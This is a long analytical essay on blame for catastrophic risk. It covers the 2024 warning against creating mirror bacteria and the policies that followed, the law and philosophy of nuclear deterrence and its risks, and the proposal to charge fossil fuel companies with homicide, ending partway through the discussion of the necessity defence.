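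In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They urged that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards against escape, unless there was compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several of them had once seen creating mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds because of their own analysis, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

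Calling the earlier work negligent would be harsh. The scientists estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so their inquiry came long before anyone could have done harm. Still, the funders could have used a little of the $4 million to ask immunologists and ecologists first.

DuPont had offered to stop production if someone presented reputable evidence of harm. "Confronting risks of mirror life", published in *Science*, calls for compelling evidence of safety before anyone creates mirror bacteria. That standard is much easier to meet for an activity that hasn't begun, since no hospital depends on mirror bacteria. WHO sees few benefits in them beyond satisfying curiosity, and notes that chemists may be able to make useful mirror-image drugs without them.

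The Congressional Research Service reports that some researchers think it unwise to raise the alarm before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or dangerous. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. British scientific advisers have also said, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, that its reversed structure might hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells. The obvious way to settle the matter would be to make a mirror bacterium and observe it, but the scientists who issued the warning don't want anyone to make one.

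A biologist who set out to build a mirror bacterium now could hardly claim that the danger had never occurred to her. If she thought the warning might be right, she would be reckless, given how little she stood to achieve. If she had honestly concluded that it was wrong, she would be at most negligent.

### What governments and scientific bodies have decided

Scientists have mostly issued statements. In February 2025, according to ECOticias, nearly 100 experts at a conference at Asilomar in California signed an appeal saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*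 quotes Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, as saying he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed the warning.

Later that year the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), a think tank, proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* described a possible "catastrophic threat to humanity" and called for a global forum to agree on red lines well before anyone could build such an organism, but none of these proposals is binding.

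The most concrete decision so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July. It bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms. It also imposes a duty to investigate, requiring researchers to state in writing, before they apply for funding, whether their work falls under the ban, and to keep reassessing it as they go. Those who fail to "recognize and report" forbidden research they did not anticipate can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

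This penalizes scientists for failing to notice, though by withdrawing funding rather than convicting them of a crime. Critics say the wording doesn't make clear what scientists are supposed to notice. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying the policy could be either too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes it is meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. A duty to investigate also has a drawback if it frightens people away from harmless and useful work.

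Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, doubt that governments can wait to see how mirror life develops and then manage the harm. RAND's *Mirror Life* says that this usual approach "does not apply". The approach more or less worked for CFCs, which take decades to do their damage and gradually disappear once production stops. NASA Earth Observatory quotes Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, as saying that the Montreal Protocol worked better than he expected. Escaped mirror bacteria, however, would keep multiplying even after people stopped making them. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) therefore urges American policymakers to start on legislation and treaties now, because both take a long time.

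虎嗅网 reported that, as of September 2026, no government had passed a law against mirror-life research. According to the American policy, stopping everyone in the country from doing dangerous research would require further legislation. Until Congress acts, a laboratory that receives no federal money has no duty under the policy to investigate, and is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks.

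## Nuclear deterrence as conditional intention and as standing risk

Governments with nuclear weapons have always known what the weapons could do, so they can't claim they were unaware of the danger. Their usual defence is that they keep the weapons so that they never have to use them. Under nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to respond to an attack by devastating the attacker's country, in the hope of preventing one.

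Critics accuse governments that rely on nuclear deterrence of intending to kill millions of innocent people if deterrence fails. They also accuse these governments of recklessness for running a continuing risk of a war nobody wants, a charge that doesn't depend on what the governments intend.

### Conditional intention in law

Criminal law accepts that an intention can be conditional. Where a crime requires a particular purpose, the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code counts a conditional purpose as sufficient, with one exception. Hawaii adopted much the same rule, and Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Conditional intent* (2015) describes the exception as a condition that "negatives the harm or evil" the offence exists to prevent. For example, a woman who breaks into a house to take a painting, but only if the painting turns out to be hers, doesn't intend to steal, because the condition removes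 the harm. A burglar who will take the painting only if the guard is asleep does intend to steal.

The best-known American case on conditional intention is the Supreme Court's *Holloway v. United States* (1999). Holloway and an accomplice stole cars from their drivers, and federal law defined carjacking as taking a car "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". The accomplice testified that they had planned to hurt nobody, but that he would have used his gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". Seven of the nine judges held that an intention to kill or seriously injure the driver if necessary to take the car was enough. Justice Thomas dissented because Congress had not defined "intent", and he would not read conditional intention into a statute that didn't mention it.

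A leader who means to destroy enemy cities if attacked seems to be in the same position as the carjacker. The enemy government's attack would be a crime, but it wouldn't make the deaths of children in those cities any less of a harm. The chance that the leader might lose his nerve wouldn't help him either. *Mens Rea and Inchoate Crimes* distinguishes purposes that include a condition from purposes that are firm in a person's mind even though some circumstance would in fact make him give up. For crimes not yet carried out, the law assumes that the firm kind is enough.

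Unlike the carjacker, who has no right to the car, the leader demands only that nobody attack his country. He also expects his threat to prevent the condition from ever arising, whereas the carjacker's threat does not make resistance a remote possibility. Katyal (1996), in *Probable Failure of Conditional Purpose*, criticizes the Code for equating conditional purposes with unconditional ones, and a condition that will probably never arise is a natural place to distinguish them. An intention is also not a crime by itself, and Holloway's mattered because he had taken cars.

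International law comes closer to condemning the threat directly. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening to use force is illegal if using it would be. But the judges could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be illegal in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

### The wrongful intentions principle

In moral philosophy, the corresponding rule is that if an act is wrong, it is also wrong to intend it. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, calls this the wrongful intentions principle and remarks that it seems so obvious that philosophers rarely argue for it. For example, a man might resolve to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again. If the neighbour never does, and so lives, the man still seems as bad, or nearly as bad, as if he had been insulted and killed him.

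McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, sets out how opponents of deterrence use the principle. They start from the traditional rules of just war, which forbid killing noncombatants intentionally and forbid force out of proportion to the good it can achieve. They argue that using nuclear weapons in the ways governments threaten would break at least one of these rules, so by the principle it is wrong to intend such a use even conditionally. Deterrence requires somebody to have that intention, so they conclude that deterrence is wrong even if it works and the weapons are never used.

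John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez defended this conclusion in their 1987 book *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*. They argued that Western deterrence included a real intention to kill Soviet civilians, and that nobody could justify it by its results, because no common scale exists for weighing mass killing against the loss of freedom. They concluded that the West should give up its deterrent even if the Soviet Union kept its own and came to dominate the world.

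The Catholic bishops of the United States accepted the principle in a pastoral letter of 1983, but stopped short of that conclusion. They doubted that any use of nuclear weapons could be justified, yet gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". Governments must not target civilians directly, plan to fight and win a nuclear war or seek superiority, and they must treat deterrence as a step towards disarmament. *Nuclear Deterrence* (1985), a note in the journal *Theological Studies*, reduces the resulting difficulty to four claims. Let *U* mean that it is permissible to use the weapons as threatened, *I* that it is permissible to intend to, and *D* that it is permissible to maintain deterrence. The bishops seem committed to

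not *U*; if not *U*, then not *I*; if *D*, then *I*; and *D*.

The last two claims together imply *I*, and the others imply its opposite, so the four can't all be true. The note proposes rejecting the claim that deterrence requires the intention, since a government could threaten vaguely and leave open what it would do. The note concedes that this puts leaders in what Catholics call a proximate occasion of sin, because people who have talked for decades about retaliating, and have the means ready, may well do it.

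McMahan thinks the principle itself is the problem. If the ban on intending to use nuclear weapons is not absolute, good enough consequences can override it, and defenders of deterrence will say that preventing a nuclear war is good enough. If the ban is absolute, keeping a deterrent that is never fired is just as wrong as destroying cities. He finds that absurd, and points out that the bishops can't have believed it either, because they gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned" acceptance that they would never have given to burning cities.

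In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) replies that two acts can both be impermissible without being equally bad. Firing a six-chamber pistol at a baby is worse with six bullets than with five, but nobody may do either. The reply answers the charge of absurdity, but it doesn't settle how much good an intention would have to do to become permissible.

### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka's argument is about cases in which the intention would do an enormous amount of good. He defines a "special deterrent situation" as one in which a defender reasonably and correctly believes four things:

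1. He probably has to intend to harm innocent people, on a condition, in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack.
2. The intention would very probably prevent the attack.
3. The harm he threatens is very large, but roughly equal to the harm of the attack, or smaller.
4. If the attack came anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka has in mind a superpower whose rival would see through a bluff. Once the rival had destroyed the superpower, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and protect nobody. In 1978 he thought the additional fallout might destroy the human race. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he later added the danger from ash and dust that would block the sun. He also replaced the third condition with a requirement that the overall balance of harms and probabilities substantially favour having the intention.

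He adds a deliberately modest moral assumption. When a disaster involving grave injustice is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results, provided that it carries at most a small risk of their doing something inherently evil. Forming the intention to retaliate meets this test, because it will very probably prevent the attack and so will probably never lead to retaliation. He concludes that it is right to form the intention although it would be wrong to carry it out, so the wrongful intentions principle is false.

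Kavka thinks the principle fails because it makes the morality of an intention depend only on the act intended. Usually that is reasonable, since intentions affect the world mainly through the acts they lead to. But a deterrent intention has effects of its own as soon as the enemy learns of it. The person who forms it may have no wish to retaliate, and will never do so if the deterrent works.

A further paradox is that a good and rational person can't simply decide to have this intention, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. To stand ready to retaliate anyway, she would have to be either unmoved by those reasons, and so not good, or moved by them but irrational. Kavka describes her as a captive in the prison of her own virtue, because she can't simply choose to do what the situation requires, though a vengeful person could do it easily.

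Her only solution is to make herself a worse person, for example by seeking out company or training that would gradually teach her to put revenge above innocent lives. Kavka's argument implies that this would be right. It also implies that a government already corrupt enough to have the intention might be wrong to reform itself. He notes that, of three people in this position, we tend to admire most the one who sincerely tries to corrupt herself and fails.

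Opponents have offered counterexamples, one of which closely resembles *Holloway*. The philosopher James Sterba describes a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. You will probably pay, so he will probably never shoot, yet his intention is plainly wrong. Kavka answers that the gunman isn't preventing any injustice. If you had stolen the money from him, and he needed it for an operation to save his child's life, his intention would be much harder to condemn. Kavka's answer seems right, but it also shows that his conclusion depends heavily on an attack being likely without the threat and unlikely with it.

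David Gauthier tried to remove the paradox by arguing that if it is rational to adopt the intention, it is rational to carry it out. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, disagrees. He argues that forming the intention and retaliating are separate acts, and that one can be right while the other is wrong. The people who stand ready to retaliate would then be both patriots who had protected their country and, in Lewis's words, "fiends in human shape". He sees no need for a single verdict on the person, and would leave that to the Last Judgment. A criminal court doesn't need one either, since it tries people for particular acts.

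### Whether deterrence needs the intention

Lewis thinks the paradox is fun for philosophers but irrelevant to real deterrence. It requires a leader who knows that retaliation would be useless, which no leader could know. After an attack, a president would know roughly where some of the explosions had been, but very little about how much of the country would survive or what the enemy had left. A counterattack might destroy missiles not yet launched, or stop the war. So leaders can honestly intend to counterattack if it would be right, and only as far as it would be right. Lewis believes this intention is enough to deter an enemy.

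The leaders Lewis describes come close to the exception in the Hawaiian statute, since someone who intends to fire only if firing would be justified resembles the woman who will take the painting only if it is hers. The official plans are a problem for this view because in the 1980s they included "massive attack options". Lewis replies that planners produce options, including some that nobody intends to carry out. He may be right, but the public would have to trust that leaders have privately ruled out what their staffs have prepared in detail.

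A leader could also bluff by building the missiles and issuing the threats while secretly resolving never to fire. Britain's system makes this possible for a prime minister. Each prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, with orders to follow if the government has been destroyed. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. A letter that forbade retaliation would deter an enemy just as well as one that ordered it, as long as it stayed secret.

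The submarine crews, however, can't be bluffing. The philosopher Anthony Kenny observed that nuclear weapons, unlike a revolver that one man can keep locked in a drawer, need thousands of people to maintain them and be ready to fire. McMahan argues that these people at least must have the conditional intention to fire, because an enemy would soon discover a bluff that included them. He adds that candidates in a democracy can't campaign on a promise to bluff, so voters who support deterrence are authorizing their leaders to have that intention too.

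Dworkin objects that the crews intend only to obey orders. This doesn't get them very far. A hired killer who waits for a telephone call also intends to obey an order, and if he knows what the order will be, he intends to kill on that condition. The crews have a better excuse if Lewis is right, since they can believe that the order would come only when a counterattack might save lives. (They will also know less than the person giving it.)

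Another suggestion is that a country could own the weapons without deciding whether to use them. McMahan tests this with two imaginary countries, Sinceria and Incertia, which face the same enemy. Sinceria's leaders firmly intend to retaliate. Incertia's leaders have scruples and deliberately make no decision, but they might still fire in the panic of an attack. The enemy senses their doubts and is more likely to attack Incertia than Sinceria.

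To use invented numbers, if Sinceria has a 1 percent chance of being attacked and a 90 percent chance of retaliating, it has a 0.9 percent chance of destroying the enemy's cities. If Incertia has a 5 percent chance of being attacked and a 40 percent chance of retaliating, its chance of doing so is 2 percent. Only Sinceria violates the wrongful intentions principle, although Incertia is more than twice as likely to commit the massacre. McMahan concludes that critics of deterrence should object to the risk that the weapons will be used, rather than to the conditional intention to use them.

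Dworkin thinks intention still matters, and he tries to isolate it with two imaginary machines that each catch half of all incoming missiles. The "autoretaliator" sends them to targets chosen by its owner, who picks the enemy's cities. The "bounce-back" device can only return them to their launch sites, which may also be near a city. Suppose both would kill the same number of civilians. If the enemy moved its people out of the cities, the autoretaliator's owner would have to target their new homes to maintain his threat, while the bounce-back device's owner would have no reason to mind. The autoretaliator works *by* endangering civilians, so Dworkin considers it as bad as ordinary deterrence, but he would allow the bounce-back device.

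Kavka accepts that the two owners differ in character, but he does not accept that only one of them acts permissibly. He says that someone trapped in a room with dynamite about to explode may throw it out of the window, even if it could injure people passing by. The example is not quite parallel, because an ordinary deterrer needs there to be people in the cities, while the person throwing the dynamite doesn't need anyone to be outside.

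### The risk to everyone else

Kavka's distinction between deliberately risking killing and risking *deliberately killing* connects the two charges against deterrence. Someone who drives a sick friend to hospital too fast deliberately risks killing. A mild young man who joins a violent gang risks deliberately killing, because he may turn into someone who does it. A government that maintains a deterrent takes both risks, since it may start a war by accident or one day decide to carry out its threat.

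Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, makes the risk to innocent people the main objection to nuclear deterrence. He counts five countries that practised deterrence at the time, with a third of the world's population. The other two-thirds, more than three billion people, lived under the same threat of a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the planet. The legal scholar George Fletcher had argued that imposing a risk is fair when those exposed to it impose a similar risk in return, as drivers do on each other. Countries without nuclear weapons impose no such risk, and Lackey points out that the nuclear powers work hard to stop them from acquiring the weapons.

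Lackey also compares deterrence with driving. If American drivers kill 20,000 people a year, and a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States, then driving would take 10,000 years to kill as many. Deterrence would be as safe for foreigners as American driving is for Americans only if it failed no more than once in 10,000 years. He doubts that anyone can honestly believe deterrence will last that long.

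The nuclear powers might reply that everyone gains from the peace. Dworkin accepts that this is the right kind of argument, since a government should be able to justify the risk to the people who bear it. But an ordinary Soviet citizen would have been safer from American missiles if there had been none. He might still have gained if the fear of nuclear war prevented an even deadlier conventional war. Dworkin says he has no idea what the evidence for that would be, and doubts that anyone else does.

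Kavka thinks it is too strict to demand that every person at risk must gain. A quarantine may harm the people it confines and still be justified by the benefit to others. This is a fair reply, but it is less convincing when the people who benefit make the decision and most of those at risk have no part in it. A quarantine, by contrast, is normally imposed by a government that answers to both the people it confines and the people it protects.

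### How likely a nuclear war is

A small risk that continues year after year becomes a large one. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* in each year, and one year's luck doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The last column of the table gives the chance that the world would have had no nuclear war between 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second country with the bomb, and 2026.

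| Chance of war each year | Chance of at least one war in 50 years | Chance of 77 years without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 99.2% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 92.6% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 46.1% |
| 5% | 92.3% | 1.9% |

The long peace is strong evidence against an average risk of 5 percent a year. It does little to distinguish 1 percent from 0.1 percent, because even at 1 percent a year, a peace this long would have had nearly an even chance. Over the next fifty years, though, an annual risk of 1 percent adds up to about 40 percent, compared with about 5 percent for an annual risk of 0.1 percent.

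The formula also assumes that every year is equally dangerous, which is false. If forty-nine years out of fifty each carried a risk of 0.1 percent and one year of crisis carried 20 percent, the total risk over the fifty years would be about 24 percent, nearly all of it from the crisis year. Averages taken from quiet periods may therefore badly understate the risk.

People who think the risk is high usually point to false alarms and close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine captain under pressure from American depth charges reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979, data from a training exercise got into the American warning system and looked like a massive Soviet attack. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly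 judged it a false alarm. In 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin.

Nobody knows how to estimate the probability of accidental nuclear war from these incidents, because somebody stopped the process each time and it is unclear how often somebody would. The world may have survived because Petrov was on duty that night, but even if he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him and then decide to fire. After these incidents, though, leaders can't claim to be unaware of the risk of accident.

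Expert estimates are not much firmer. The engineer Martin Hellman considered only crises like the one in 1962, and put the annual risk of one ending in nuclear war at 0.02 to 0.5 percent. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked specialists for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. Their median answer was 5 percent, or roughly 0.24 percent a year. A group with good forecasting records gave 1 percent, or about 0.05 percent a year. These figures make 1 percent a year look high, though the 2024 estimates exclude smaller nuclear wars. Good forecasters earn their records on questions that resolve within months, and there has been no nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states against which to test anyone's forecasts.

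### Whether a nuclear war could cause extinction

Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war might come from hunger. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that soot from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. They assumed that burning cities would send 150 million tonnes of soot high into the atmosphere, which is disputed. A group at Los Alamos modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. In 2025 a committee of the US National Academies reported large uncertainties at every stage, from how cities burn to how societies would cope with failed harvests.

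Even five billion deaths would leave some three billion people alive, many of them in places such as Australia and New Zealand where food might still grow. Extinction would probably require something more, such as a worse winter than the models predict or a collapse from which the survivors never recovered. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance that nuclear war would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.55 percent, and the median forecaster put it at 0.074 percent.

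The lower of these figures is about one in 100,000 per year. That is about ten thousand times the risk allowed by the "asteroid test" that physicists discussed for colliders, and ten billion times the limit that Kent derived from the rules for nuclear waste. If either standard applied, no government could keep a large nuclear arsenal. But the collider's benefit was knowledge, whereas defenders of deterrence claim that deterrence prevents the same catastrophe it risks causing.

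### Comparing deterrence with disarmament

A risk is unjustifiable only if there was a better option. The choice-of-evils defence rests on a similar comparison. A country that gave up its weapons while its rival kept them might face attack, nuclear blackmail or conquest, and those dangers belong in the comparison too.

Lackey made the comparison for unilateral American disarmament in an earlier article. He estimated that a two-sided nuclear war would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. If the aim is to save lives, deterrence is then the better policy only if disarming would make an attack more than fifteen times as likely as war is under deterrence. If the chance of war under deterrence is 4.9 percent over fifty years, the chance of attack after disarmament would have to be at least 73 percent for deterrence to be the better policy.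 If the chance of war under deterrence is 39.5 percent, deterrence can't be the better policy, because fifteen times that figure is more than 100 percent.

This result is powerful if the ratio is right, but the ratio is a guess about two wars that have never happened. It also covers only deaths, and Lackey acknowledges that many people also care about blackmail and domination. Russell Hardin and Kavka both published criticisms of his case for unilateral disarmament. Dworkin complains that writers in such disputes assign numbers to probabilities and values more or less arbitrarily, and quotes an American official who had heard people talk about calculated risk for years but had never seen a calculation.

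If nobody can show whether keeping or abandoning a nuclear deterrent is safer, it is hard to call a leader reckless just for keeping one. McMahan's own objection, that citizens should not support a policy that risks mass murder in their name, is also outweighed if abandoning deterrence would be much worse.

But leaders have more than two options. They can have fewer weapons, promise not to use them first, or stop keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning that may be false. Lewis argues that deterrence is easy. He believes that an arsenal that was puny by the standards of 1984 deterred Stalin, and that intending to do more than a useful counterattack would be needlessly dangerous. If he is right, the benefits of deterrence can't justify all the risk in present policies, because a government could have most of the same protection with less danger. The comparison with a robber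 who could have got his money by working is unfair to deterrence as such, but it fits the parts of an arsenal that add risk and no safety.

A government cannot claim credit for restraint that it owed anyway. Lackey calls frivolous the suggestion that the United States made the world safer by not attacking the Soviet Union while it was weaker. He compares this to a driver expecting thanks for staying sober.

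### Arms control and doctrine in 2026

The trend has been away from these safer options. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The two countries own nearly nine-tenths of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, and China has been quickly expanding its much smaller arsenal. A UN treaty in force since 2021 bans both using nuclear weapons and threatening to use them, but none of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined it.

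Official doctrines also cover more than the case philosophers usually discuss, which is nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack. In November 2024 Russia widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons to include a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory, or those of Belarus. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but the United States never has. A threat of first use is harder to defend as a conditional intention, since it might be carried out against an enemy that has used no nuclear weapons, and it gives both sides a reason to fire early in a crisis. Lackey points out that even if it is permissible to deter an attack on oneself, it doesn't follow that it is permissible to extend the threat to other purposes.

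Under American guidance published in 2013, the United States will not intentionally target civilians, and its plans must respect the laws of war. This changes the grade of fault more than the number of deaths. Many military targets are in or near cities, so a president who ordered a large strike on them would be practically certain to kill civilians, even if that was not his purpose. The Model Penal Code calls this state of mind knowledge. The Catholic bishops gave the distinction little weight. They called it "a perverted political policy or moral casuistry" to justify killing a million people because they happened to live near a target.

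### Leaders, planners and publics

Leaders who intend to destroy cities if attacked have a conditional purpose to kill, as Holloway's accomplice did. Leaders who would strike military targets, knowing what else they would hit, have conditional knowledge. Those who would fire only if it were justified, as Lewis hopes, have neither, although they may misjudge what is justified with only minutes to decide. The public usually can't tell which kind of leader it has, and a leader who has avoided thinking about the question may not know either.

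The charge of recklessness requires no such guesswork. Every leader of a nuclear power knows that there is a risk of catastrophic war, and with so many lives at stake even 0.05 percent a year is substantial. The charge therefore depends on whether the risk is justified. A leader has serious reasons for keeping some deterrent against an armed rival, and those reasons also make it difficult to accuse her of extreme indifference to life. Her justification is much weaker for keeping missiles on a hair trigger or refusing inexpensive ways to prevent false alarms. Under German law, it would also matter whether she trusts that there will be no war or has resigned herself to one. Government shelters, and orders for submarines to follow if their country is destroyed, suggest that she takes the possibility of war seriously.

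Planners and commanders share that awareness and often know more than the leader about how a system might fail. They don't choose the policy, so they can be blamed only for the part of the risk they control. An officer who hides a fault in the warning system from the president is reckless, even if the president's policy is justified.

McMahan holds the citizens of a democracy responsible for what they authorize, because leaders make the nuclear threat in their name. The philosopher Stanley Benn went further and thought that deterrence corrupts a whole society. McMahan considers that overstated, since the policy doesn't depend on most people intending anything, only on their not thinking about it, and most don't. A single voter has almost no influence on the risk and little access to the facts, which weakens the case for calling this inattention negligent. Someone who campaigns for a more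 dangerous arsenal is more to blame.

Citizens of a dictatorship do not authorize what their rulers do. Lewis described the people of Moscow as their rulers' slaves and fellow victims of the same threat. Yet they would make up most of the dead if the United States retaliated.

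## Fossil fuel companies and the proposal to charge them with homicide

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the deaths that critics of deterrence fear haven't happened. Burning coal, oil and gas, by contrast, is already killing people by heating the planet, though far too few to threaten human extinction. So many companies and customers contribute to the warming that it is hard to say who killed any particular person.

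In *Climate Homicide* (*Harvard Environmental Law Review*, 2024), Arkush and Braman argue that American prosecutors could charge fossil fuel companies with every kind of homicide short of first-degree murder, which they don't consider. Arkush runs the climate programme at Public Citizen, a campaign group, and Braman teaches law at George Washington University. They do not claim that the companies wanted anyone to die.

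### What the companies knew and what they said

In 1959 the physicist Edward Teller warned oil executives that carbon dioxide from their fuels could melt the ice caps and submerge New York. In the late 1970s James Black, a scientific adviser at Exxon, told the company's Management Committee that warming could reduce or destroy the harvests of entire nations.

In February 1980 a task force of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbying group, recorded in its minutes a forecast that temperatures would rise 1°C by 2005, which would be "barely noticeable", 2.5°C by 2038, with "major economic consequences", and 5°C by 2067, with "globally catastrophic effects". The task force also recorded that there was "no leeway" in the time for acting.

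In public, the companies gave a different account. Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, claimed in 1997 that the earth was cooler than twenty years before. In 1998 the API drafted a plan to defeat the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, by making people doubt that humans influence the climate. Arkush and Braman count at least 40 groups that the industry paid to spread such doubts. Meanwhile, companies were designing their own platforms and refineries to withstand higher seas and stronger storms.

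The article emphasises the phrase "globally catastrophic", but a defence lawyer would point out that the phrase described warming of 5°C. The article puts the warming so far at 1.1°C, close to the level described in the same minutes as barely noticeable. The minutes are therefore poor evidence that the companies foresaw the deaths a prosecutor could charge today. Other papers are more useful to the prosecution. The New Republic's *The First Wrongful Death Suit Against Big Oil* quotes a forecast by the companies of "suffering and death due to thermal extremes".

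Most of the published documents come from Exxon, and the article often uses them as evidence about the whole industry. It acknowledges that a prosecutor would have to prove what each defendant knew.

### The charges, grade by grade

For negligent homicide, a prosecutor need only prove that a company should have noticed the risk of death. The internal research makes this easy to prove, because a competent company would notice a danger described in its own reports. It also makes the charge slightly odd, because a company that read those reports did notice the risk. The charge is mainly useful as a fallback, in case the jury believes executives who say they thought the science was wrong.

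Involuntary manslaughter, as the article defines it, requires recklessness. The documents show that the companies knew of the risk, so the jury would mainly have to decide whether taking it was justified. Arkush and Braman say the companies should have stopped selling fossil fuels, cut back gradually or at least warned the public loudly. Stopping would have left people without fuel, while a warning would have reduced the companies' profits somewhat and done little harm to anyone else. The argument for recklessness is therefore more convincing when applied to the companies' denial of the risk than to their sales.

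Depraved-heart murder requires extreme indifference to human life. The article compares the companies to James Malone, who shot his friend in a game of Russian Poker, and finds them worse because they had read the scientific literature, while he made a foolish mistake about a revolver. The companies were certainly better informed, but Malone played only for amusement, whereas a company that sells heating oil keeps people warm. The denial is again better evidence than the sale of fuel, because if a company misled people about a danger only to protect its profits, it gave their lives very little weight.

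Prosecutors might also avoid having to prove the companies' state of mind about causing death. In many states, a person who causes a death while committing another crime is guilty of manslaughter or murder, and the other crime could be fraud. No state lists fraud among the crimes that can support a murder charge, though several let the jury decide whether a crime was dangerous in the circumstances. Prosecutors would still have to prove the fraud. New York failed to do so in a civil case in 2019, when a judge rejected its claim that Exxon had misled investors.

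The article says there is a strong case that the companies *knew* their conduct would kill, which under the Model Penal Code would be murder even without proof that the risk was unjustifiable. When billions of people each face a tiny risk, it is practically certain that somebody will die. But this is also true of car manufacturers and governments that build motorways, and courts don't treat them as murderers, so the authors are wise to base their murder charge on recklessness instead.

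### Proving that a company caused a death

American courts usually ask whether the victim would have died without the defendant's act, and whether the death was a foreseeable result of it. According to Arkush and Braman, most treat an act as a cause of death if it contributed to the death or hastened it. In one California case, several people fired guns and nobody could tell whose bullet had killed a bystander. The court allowed a jury to find that the defendant had contributed to the death by joining in. Under the Model Penal Code, the jury decides whether the death was too remote or accidental to have a just bearing on the defendant's guilt.

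A gunfight involves only a few people, whereas many emitters have contributed to warming over more than a century. Inside Climate News' *Should Big Oil Be Tried for Homicide?* reports that the five largest investor-owned companies account for 11 percent of carbon dioxide emissions since 1854, or about 2 percent each on average. If warming is proportional to emissions, each has added an average of roughly 0.02°C. Nobody could prove that a particular person would have survived a heatwave if the world had been 0.02°C cooler.

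Causes' *Researchers Call For Charging Big Oil With Homicide* quotes the objection that prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a storm would not have occurred without the company's emissions. This slightly overstates the burden, because extra heat can kill someone in a heatwave that would have happened anyway. But prosecutors would still need some proof about the individual death. *Burrage v. United States* (2014) concerned a man who died after taking heroin and other drugs. The US Supreme Court held that it was not enough, under the federal drug law in question, for the heroin to have contributed to his death. State courts need not follow that decision in homicide cases, but the companies' lawyers would cite it.

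Deaths are much easier to link to warming as a whole. One study attributed 35 percent of heat deaths in a group of American cities between 1991 and 2018 to climate change, or 1,110 deaths a year. But if we know only that a person died of heat in one of those cities, the chance that climate change killed him is just 35 percent. That would not meet the civil standard of "more likely than not", let alone the criminal one. A prosecutor would have a better chance with deaths from an exceptional event such as the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, which scientists called "virtually impossible" without climate change.

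Prosecutors could also charge the companies together, as conspirators in deceiving the public. They would then have to show that governments would have acted sooner if the companies had been honest. This is uncertain because the science was already public. Exxon's scientists published 53 peer-reviewed papers on climate between 1983 and 2014, and in all of them they agreed that humans cause global warming.

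The companies might argue that their customers caused the harm by burning the fuel. According to the article, another person's act breaks the chain of causation only if nobody could have expected it, and these customers used the product exactly as the companies intended. It is also no defense that someone else would have sold the fuel. Both points are legally sound, though the customers may still share the blame.

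### Benefits, government approval and the high-emissions scenario

Fossil fuel companies have argued that restricting their products would do more harm than good by making people poorer. In a criminal case, this would be a defence of necessity, also called choice of evils. Arkush and Braman say it would fail. Most states that allow the defence exclude homicide from it, require an imminent threat and deny it to people who helped to create the danger. Arkush and Braman find that only Nebraska and Pennsylvania have enacted the Model Penal Code's looser version. Courts there also require the threat to be immediate, and warning the public would not have suddenly made anyone poor.

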